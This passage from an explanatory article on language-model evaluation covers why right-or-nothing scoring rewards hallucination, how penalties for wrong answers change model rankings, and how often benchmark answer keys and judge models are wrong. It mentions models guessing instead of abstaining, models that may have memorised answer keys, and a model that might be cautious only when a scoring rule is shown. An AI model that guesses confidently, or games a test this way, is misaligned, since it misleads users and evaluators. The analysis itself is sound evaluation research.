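For the first argument, suppose that every statement in the training text is true. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training text, but it would then predict new text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore need to show that a good predictor makes errors, which they do by proving that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

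Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. Let E be the number of plausible errors and V the number of valid statements. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ

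Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, when the two frequencies differ, raising or lowering the probability of all those statements together reduces the log loss.

The proof covers the two possible mistakes in classification. If the model accepts an error, it has given that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid statement, that statement belongs to a low-probability group that still makes up a substantial share of real text. A model with a small δ must write statements from this group about as often as they appear in real text, and most of those it writes will be false because the group contains few valid statements and many errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half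 of the test.

If the training text never mentions a person, the model has no pattern from which to learn their birthday, so it can only give each date a probability of 1/365. Leaving abstentions aside, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model rejects every date because 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364. It correctly rejects the 364 wrong dates but also rejects the right one, which gives it an error rate of 1/2 on the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula therefore gives a writing error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is consistent with a model that picks dates at random being wrong 364 times in 365.

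Kalai and colleagues adapt a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how common such gaps are. If 20% of the birds in a large sample belong to species seen only once, then about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not in the sample. Similarly, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on an answer the model never saw. The right answer might as well have been picked at random after training, so no training method can do better than chance on it.

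This bound applies to arbitrary facts, each with one right answer and one way to write it. It sets no meaningful minimum for errors about national capitals, which appear repeatedly in training data and which models rarely get wrong. But it doesn't explain invented book and article references, since real ones also tend to appear in several places. The researchers suggest that a neural network may store such references badly.

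The argument also does not show that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The bound applies to models that closely match the statistics of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from those statistics.

### Why right-or-nothing grading rewards guessing

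The second argument is that most tests discourage developers from making this change. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore gives a higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a guess may score higher than "I don't know", because a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

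The survey covers only prominent leaderboards. One of them is part of HELM, a much larger collection of tests, some of which do reward abstention. In one HELM question, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing. The model must say who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

Two OpenAI models show what accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions with a single answer:

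| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told in the prompt that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had been abstaining on some questions that it could guess correctly.

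### How large should the penalty be?

A grader can make abstention worthwhile by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. The expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. So if the grader wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident, the penalty should be:

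L = t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model's confidence in its answer is 60%, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score from answering when 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-nothing) | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
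| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Awarding t points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. With t at 0.75, the model that is 60% sure would have an expected score of 0.6 if it answered and a guaranteed 0.75 if it abstained.

Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including some Indian entrance exams, and the American SAT once did too. The threshold is hard to choose because the harm from an error depends on how the answer is used. For example, a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity may cause harm, while a wrong guess about an acronym usually doesn't.

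### How a penalty reorders models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, had an automated system write 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer from memory, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is:

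index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count only in the total. The table shows four models at the launch in November 2025. The wrong answers and every index score except Claude 4.1 Opus's were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
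| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | About 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers as GPT-5 but scored higher on the index. However, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

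A model can have a high index even if it rarely abstains when it can't answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, mainly because it was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. That works out to about 53% right and 40% wrong, so it abstained on very few of the questions it couldn't answer.

Scores have since risen a great deal. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. The company has removed questions that had become too easy, but Claude Fable 5.2 still reaches 79% accuracy and an index of 67 on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It now ranks first with or without the penalty.

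The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. Fable 5.2's scores imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong, out of the 21% that weren't right, for a rate of roughly 57%. This means that Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't produce the right one, not that 57% of its answers are false. The measure can't be used alone either, because a model can get a low rate by knowing little and rarely answering. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

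### Should the question state the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which are questions that include the scoring rule. For example, a question might state that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. They want to add such instructions to popular existing benchmarks because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test. When the penalty for a wrong answer is stated, one model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas when it is hidden, a model that abstains often wins at some penalties and one that rarely abstains wins at others.

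They tested the idea on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell shows the average score without this check and then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
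| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy (the first column), so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. It always helps when the penalties are stated.

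The experiment is weaker evidence for open rubrics than it appears. The check helped all four models even when the penalty of 1 was unstated, so penalizing errors was enough to reverse the result. The improvement at a stated penalty of 0 comes from a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. Stating the penalty did help even without the check, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

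The proposal itself is also open to objections. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model might therefore learn to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule, and otherwise keep guessing. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for "probably 1932", which may be the most useful answer an unsure model can give. It also treats a date one year off the same as a date a century off.

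The claim that accuracy leaderboards encourage developers to train models to guess is plausible but also unproven, because the experiment tested how scoring rules rate a method, not how developers respond to those rules. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so leaderboards evidently don't prevent a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

### Can models tell how sure they are?

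A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model is calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration gives evaluators a reference for uncertainty, and they can use it without settling whether the model has beliefs. They need a few hundred answers to tell whether 80% was the right level of confidence, because a single answer can't show this.

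The evaluator first needs a number for each answer. They can ask the model to state its confidence, or show it its own answer and compare the probabilities it gives to the tokens "True" and "False". They then group answers with similar confidence and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of answers) × |share right − average confidence|

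Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. The first group is right 75% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points, and the second has no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Under a confidence threshold of 0.8, where the penalty for each wrong answer is 4, the model would answer the first 60 questions and score 45 − 15 × 4 = −15. It would have scored zero by abstaining.

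A low calibration error isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful. The same model could reduce its calibration error to zero by stating 65% every time, since 65 of its 100 answers are right, but its confidence would no longer help anyone choose which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that hallucinates constantly but is perfectly calibrated because it always answers wrongly with 0% confidence. The Brier score, applied to confidence in answers instead of forecasts, partly solves this problem because it also rewards a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

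Post-training can damage calibration. The OpenAI preprint reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. It also suggests a test of "behavioral calibration", in which the evaluator states a series of thresholds and checks whether the model's answers are reliable enough at each one. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models had negative scores at stated penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

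Training can improve a model's decision whether to answer, but not reliably so far. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong answers brought no consistent gain in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. A separately trained selector, which estimated whether each answer was right and withheld doubtful ones, did better. On the trivia questions it was trained for, the share answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, the selector still scored below a policy of always abstaining. Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain when unsure but doesn't help it recognize when it is unsure.

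The size of the incentive matters too. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical entrance exam questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward that they varied. If that reward is r, answering has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

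| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Compared with only having the option to abstain, the highest reward cut Qwen's wrong answers from 27.3% to 10.3%, but it also cut its right answers from 65.4% to 48.0%. Granite stopped answering altogether. That was close to the best policy, because Granite was right on only 47% of the questions before training, and an answer now needed a 65% chance of being right to be worthwhile. But some questions were still worth answering, since with a reward of 0 Granite had answered about a fifth of all the questions and got roughly 70% of those right.

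## How far can an answer key be trusted?

Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones works only if the grader can tell them apart. Most benchmarks use an answer key for this, so a score can be misleading if the grader misjudges whether an answer matches the key or if the key is wrong.

### Four ways to match an answer to the key

Exact match gives credit only if the answer and the key are the same string, usually after a program has lowercased both and removed punctuation and words like "the". It takes little compute and is predictable, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the key.

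Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE come from translation and summarization, where two good outputs almost never have the same wording. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002, counts how many of the output's words and two- to four-word sequences also appear in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, from 2004, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Averaged over many texts, these scores can help compare systems. They are a poor way to decide whether one short answer is right, because a single "not" reverses the meaning but barely changes the overlap.

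Even multiple choice doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a language model replies in free text. A program has to work out which option the reply selects before the grader can compare that letter with the answer key.

A judge model can also do the matching, as in SimpleQA. This is easier than judging without a reference, because the model only has to decide whether the reply gives the same answer as the key, not solve the problem.

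Suppose a test asks which chamber of the heart pumps blood to the body, and the key is "left ventricle". The methods grade these two invented replies very differently:

| Method | "It isn't the right ventricle; it's the left one." | "It isn't the left ventricle; it's the right one." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | Wrong |
| Share of the reply's words found in the key (as in BLEU, single words only) | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
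| Share of the key's words found in the reply (as in ROUGE) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Multiple choice, with a program that searches for the wording of an option | Wrong, because it finds "right ventricle" | Right, because it finds "left ventricle" |
| A competent judge model | Right | Wrong |

Exact match and word overlap can't tell the replies apart, and the multiple-choice program gets both backwards.

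Real answers are usually less awkward, and overlap is then somewhat informative. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had twelve models answer medical exam questions without seeing the choices, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare the answers with the key. Answers that the judge accepted contained 71% of the key's words on average, with rarer words counting for more, while rejected answers contained 21%. If we picked one accepted and one rejected answer at random, the accepted one would have the higher overlap about 84% of the time. That is well above chance, but a grader that put one pair in six in the wrong order would be too unreliable to mark an exam.

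### What happens when a program can't find the answer?

Sometimes a model's reply to a multiple-choice question doesn't name any of the options, and the developers of the grading program have to decide how to score it. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives an example from the MMAD benchmark. A model is asked whether an industrial part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and replies "The object is a nail." MMAD's official grading program picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, however distant it is. In this case it picks "Yes", which is the right answer, so the model gets a point. A program that counts replies as wrong when they name no option would give it none.

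Hasan and Lwowski ran five small open models that can interpret images, stored their replies, and graded the same replies under different rules. On MMAD, the choice of rule made no difference to the three models that reliably answered with a letter. The other two often described the picture instead:

| Model | Unreadable replies | Accuracy, closest option | Accuracy, unreadable counted as wrong |
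|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

Neither column gives the true accuracy. People who didn't know the right answers read 110 of the unreadable replies and found that the model had chosen an option in only 23% of them. The closest-option rule still marked 72% of the replies correct. Counting them all as wrong was too harsh, because 17% gave the right answer in words, such as "No."

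Small details of the grading program can affect scores as much as the rule for unreadable replies. The official grader for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, looks for "The answer is B." and doesn't recognize "The answer is (B)." When it can't find an answer, it picks one at random. Accepting the parentheses raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

A test program can misread even a clear answer. A reasoning model may list the options before it chooses one, so the first letter in its reply may not be its answer. MMAD comes with thirteen versions of its test program; eleven read the last letter and two read the first. One reasoning model scored 78.4% when the last letter was read and 68.9% when the first was, although every reply contained a readable letter. Changing only the rule for unreadable replies didn't robustly change the ranking of the models, but a hospital or factory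 choosing a small model may care more about its accuracy than its rank.

### How well do judge models compare answers?

Language model judges are good at comparing simple answers with an answer key. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used GPT-5 to grade answers to mathematics problems from Korean college entrance exams. For problems whose answer is a whole number, they also wrote rules that extracted the final number from each reply and compared it with the key. GPT-5 and the rules agreed on 99.31% of the replies from which the rules could extract an answer.

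The rules extracted an answer from only 74.1% of the replies, so the judge's accuracy on the others is unknown. On the replies where the rules did extract an answer, the judge was probably more than 99.31% accurate. Of the 483 disagreements, 463 came from rules that guessed which number in a long reply was the final answer. When the reply was a bare number or put its answer in a marked box, the judge and the rules disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 replies, but a program can already grade those replies. The comparison doesn't cover the problems that need a judge, which are the third of the exam set whose answers aren't whole numbers.

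Harder mathematics is a better test of how far an answer key can be trusted. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) cleaned up Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and used two judges to grade five models' answers to 4,181 of the problems. Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's creators had supplied, and GPT-5 mini both had the answer key. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another almost 4 points higher. The judges also ranked the models differently, and only GPT-5 mini put Gemini 3 Pro first.

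Two mathematicians then examined 100 cases in which the judges disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Excluding 14 cases with a faulty problem or key, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4%. Its usual error was to treat equal expressions as different. In one problem, the key was a sum of n terms, each the smaller of n + 1 − i and 2i − 1, while GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3 rounded up. The two are always equal, but showing this takes a short proof. Checking an answer against the key can therefore require solving a mathematical problem, and a judge weaker than the model it grades will tend to mark unfamiliar but correct answers wrong.

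A stronger judge can't correct for a bad key if it is told to trust the key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, including (2, 1) and (3, 1). GPT-5 answered with a formula that covers every such pair, including (9, 2), which the key omits. That pair qualifies because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 81 + 4 = 85. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions and marked the better answer wrong, while Omni-Judge ignored similar instructions and marked it right. In another problem, a figure was missing, and GPT-5 asked for it. GPT-5 mini marked that response wrong too, because the key's answer was 23.

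Grading medical answers involves fewer proofs but just as many judgments about whether two answers are the same. Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of their judge's verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other borderline because the key's answer was breaks in double-stranded DNA and the model's was DNA damage in general. Fifty verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent, but they are reasonable evidence that the judge was not badly miscalibrated.

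### Does a match measure the right ability?

Even if the key is right and the grader matches answers perfectly, the score may not measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, meaning how well a test measures the ability it is named after. For example, if a model fails a vision test because it writes "The object is a nail" rather than using the required format, the test may be measuring how well the model follows formatting instructions.

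Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found recurring problems in how the benchmarks defined the ability they were meant to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. They concluded that these problems weaken many of the claims researchers base on the results. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The review recommends that developers check how much a required answer format affects the score, and validate any program that extracts answers from replies. Hasan and Lwowski's results show how much validating the extraction program can matter.

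Answer choices are another source of doubt. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the choices, average accuracy on the same medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two models trained specifically for medicine dropped the most, by about 40 and 38 points. For many questions, the models could probably pick the correct answer from a list but not produce it without one. Doctors aren't given four options for each patient, so the lower figure may better reflect what matters in a clinic.

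But removing the choices can also make a good key incomplete. One question in the set is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?", and the key is "CRISPR". Without the four options, the question has other true answers, such as TALENs, an older gene-editing technique. A judge that only compares answers with the key would have to mark TALENs wrong, so some of the 31-point drop may come from the test rather than the models. To find out how much, someone would have to check which rejected answers were actually false.

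### How common are wrong keys?

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) sorts flawed questions into three categories: ambiguous questions, wrong keys, and grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key is "4". Audits often combine ambiguous questions and wrong keys in a single error rate, so a 6% rate doesn't necessarily mean that 6% of the listed answers are wrong.

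MMLU is a widely used set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. In a project called MMLU-Redux, experts rechecked a sample of questions from every subject and estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. These include unclear questions and questions with several right options or none. The error rate varies widely by subject, and was 57% among the virology questions they examined.

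Harder tests can have worse answer keys. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions, which specialists wrote to be difficult for models. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, reported in July 2025 that published research conflicted with the listed answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's creators partly replicated this finding. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it is probably not a gas.

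Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and planned a full human review before releasing corrected scores.

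Fewer people can check difficult questions, which explains part of the pattern. How developers select questions probably explains some of the rest. Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions on which leading models' answers were marked wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong keys, and a model answers 80% of the 95 sound ones correctly. It fails 19 sound questions and appears to fail all 5 faulty ones. A test made up of those 24 questions has an error rate of 21%, about four times that of the submissions. Filtering with a better model raises the error rate further, because it removes more of the sound questions.

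### Can agreement among models reveal a wrong key?

An answer key is worth rechecking when a dozen good models all agree on a different answer. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU by giving 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes the results.

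The researchers could resolve 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of these errors, and the other 29 were new. The models' answer was right in 61 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and one had a correct option that none of the models had chosen.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP, the total value of what the country produces, when someone buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They are right, because the purchase raises consumer spending and lowers net exports by the same amount. Anyone can check this from the definition of GDP without trusting the models.

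However, only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among the questions led to unanimous disagreement, so the other 51 (60%) would have stayed in the test. The method misses an error if even one model gives the keyed answer, or if the models disagree about the right answer. Unanimous disagreement was a good reason to check a key in this experiment, but the method could not show that the remaining keys were correct.

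Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about agreement in *Unanimously Wrong*. They had Qwen3-8B, a small model, answer each medical question eight times. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and the model got 100 of those wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Both studies observed models agreeing on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance checked the disputed questions and found bad keys, while Wang and colleagues treated the key as correct and counted every mismatch as a model error. Wang and colleagues are probably right about most of their mismatches, because on all but 12 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, at least one of Nananukul and Kejriwal's twelve models, most of them stronger than Wang's, matched the key. Eight answers from one small model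 are also much weaker evidence of a bad key than one answer each from twelve leading models, since all eight can repeat the same gap in the small model's knowledge.

Unanimous disagreement with the key is stronger evidence of an error when the models rarely agree on a wrong answer to a correctly keyed question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and the models unanimously give the true answer to 40% of those 50, as in the MMLU study. That correctly flags 20 wrong keys.

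- If the models also agree on a wrong answer to just one of the 950 sound questions, 20 of the 21 flags are correct, or 95%.
- If they agree on a wrong answer to 8% of the sound questions, roughly the rate for Qwen3-8B on MedQA, there are 76 false flags. Only 20 of 96 flags are correct, or 21%.

Checking an answer key with models from different companies helps, but their mistakes are far from independent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, versus an expected 26–27% if their errors were unrelated. The models unanimously disagreed with the key on 134 of 1,500 questions, which the study treats as candidates for review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three disputed science questions by hand and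 found independent support for the key being wrong in only one.

### Why models shouldn't correct their own exam

An answer key is supposed to be an independent check on the models. Replacing its answer wherever the models all agree on a different one would be easy, but it would make the key less independent. If the models share an error, the change adds that error to the key and gives each of them a point for it, while a later model that answers correctly loses a point. The scores of the models used to revise the key can only go up, and the revised test partly measures agreement with them.

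Deleting the disputed questions is less harmful, because no false answer enters the key, but it still favors the models that voted. The key marked all of them wrong on each deleted question, so removing it raises their scores even if the key was right. This matters for Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit of medical keys, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 612 questions in three groups without seeing any other model's answers. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

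| Group | Questions examined | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed the question | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed about it | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models got it right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 flagged keys were judged simply wrong. Most of the others were ambiguous or had an equally defensible alternative. On one question, about whether a common disability index "alone" is an adequate measure of stroke patients' recovery, all twelve models answered "no", but the key is "yes". Other questions contained garbled options or referred to a missing figure.

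Removing the 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, but most of that gain was automatic and isn't evidence that bad keys had lowered the scores. The best overall score in the study was 88.3% of 3,076 questions. Dropping 65 questions that every model missed raises it to 90.2%, whether or not those questions were flawed.

The last group in the table covers errors that disagreement can never reveal, because the models agree with the wrong key. Finding none in 60 questions is reassuring, but the rate could still be as high as about 5%, or some 70 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models got right. The auditor was also a language model, so it might share the models' mistakes. No clinician reviewed the flags, and the researchers present the audit as a list for clinicians to check.

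Asking models to reconsider adds little without new information. When Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to play devil's advocate against its 746 unanimous MedQA answers, the majority answer never changed. When they gave it documents that challenged its answers, it changed 14.0–26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers across three sets of medical questions, and only 3.3–5.5% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning sign, but the model kept around three quarters or more of its wrong answers. A textbook, a proof or a specialist who hasn't seen the models' answers provides a much better reason to change a key.

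### How wrong keys distort a score

On a test where 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, a perfect model doesn't get a perfect score. A less accurate model can beat it if its training data contained the answer key:

| Model | Points on 950 sound questions | Points on 50 faulty questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every question | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Right on 96% of the sound questions and has memorized the faulty keys | 912 | 50 | 96.2% |

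Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A second model that gives the key's wrong answer on all 50 scores higher if it gets more than 900 of the other 950 right, or 94.7%. The second model may have seen the test, but it doesn't need to have. If the question writers took their wrong answers from common misconceptions, a model that learned the same misconceptions from web text will match them. Either way, a score above 95% on this test is evidence of a problem.

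It's hard to tell how often this happens. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for memorization by showing models the first half of a question and asking for the rest, sometimes naming the benchmark it came from. Naming the benchmark made essentially no difference, and only 14 of 4,320 completions were near-verbatim. This is fairly good evidence against word-for-word memorization of the questions, although a model could remember an answer without being able to recite the question. Ballon and colleagues found a more suspicious case in Omni-MATH, where one problem asks for the smallest positive whole number that appears in no problem statement at a particular 2023 competition. Nobody could work that out without the competition papers, yet GPT-5 answered it correctly.

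Wrong keys also matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the recorded errors. If 5% of keys are wrong and a model always loses the point on those questions, wrong keys cause about a tenth of the recorded errors for a model that answers half of the sound questions correctly. That share rises to about a third for a model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, and to nearly three quarters at 98%.

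### Do wrong keys change rankings?

Wrong keys can lower every score without changing the order. Suppose each question has four options and 5% of keys are wrong at random. A model loses a point when it gives the true answer to a faulty question, and occasionally gains one when it errs and happens to choose the option in the key. If a is its real accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the other three options:

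recorded score = 0.95 × a + 0.05 × (1 − a)/3

A model with 90% accuracy scores 85.7%, and one with 80% accuracy scores 76.3%. The better model's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9.3.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks on broadly these grounds in the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt argues that models' exact scores often change on new data, while their rankings stay surprisingly stable. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, accuracies fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but the order of the models stayed nearly the same. Work by Florian Dorner and Hardt suggests that the best way to find the better of two classifiers on a fixed budget is usually to collect one imperfect label for each of many examples instead of several labels for each of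 a few.

The medical audit is consistent with this. Removing the 125 questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash moved ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, with which it had been tied. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because every model missed 65 of those questions, so only the other 60 could have affected the order. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* found similar stability when it compared two ways of getting an answer from a model. Dropping 140 disputed questions changed the average gap between the two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

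Hardt's argument is strongest when the errors are unrelated to the models being compared. Memorized keys violate that condition because they help some models more than others, and Hardt and colleagues warn that language models differ in how much they have trained for the kind of task being tested. The Omni-MATH results show that a weak judge also violates the condition.

Wrong answer keys can also change the ranking of models with close scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite research on ten common test sets that found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and that a small increase in that share can be enough to reverse the order of two models. In their own study, well under one point separates the leading models. One point is about 31 questions, and the audit rejected the answer keys for 60 questions on which those models disagreed.

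## Do software tests and formal proofs settle what is correct?

Graders of computer code can run the output instead of comparing it with an answer key, which may be wrong. A program meant to sort a list passes if it returns the list in order, however much it differs from the program the grader had in mind. A computer can also check every step of some mathematical proofs. But a person still has to write the tests or state the theorem, and may leave out part of what people want or add something they never asked for.

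### How does SWE-bench grade a code change?

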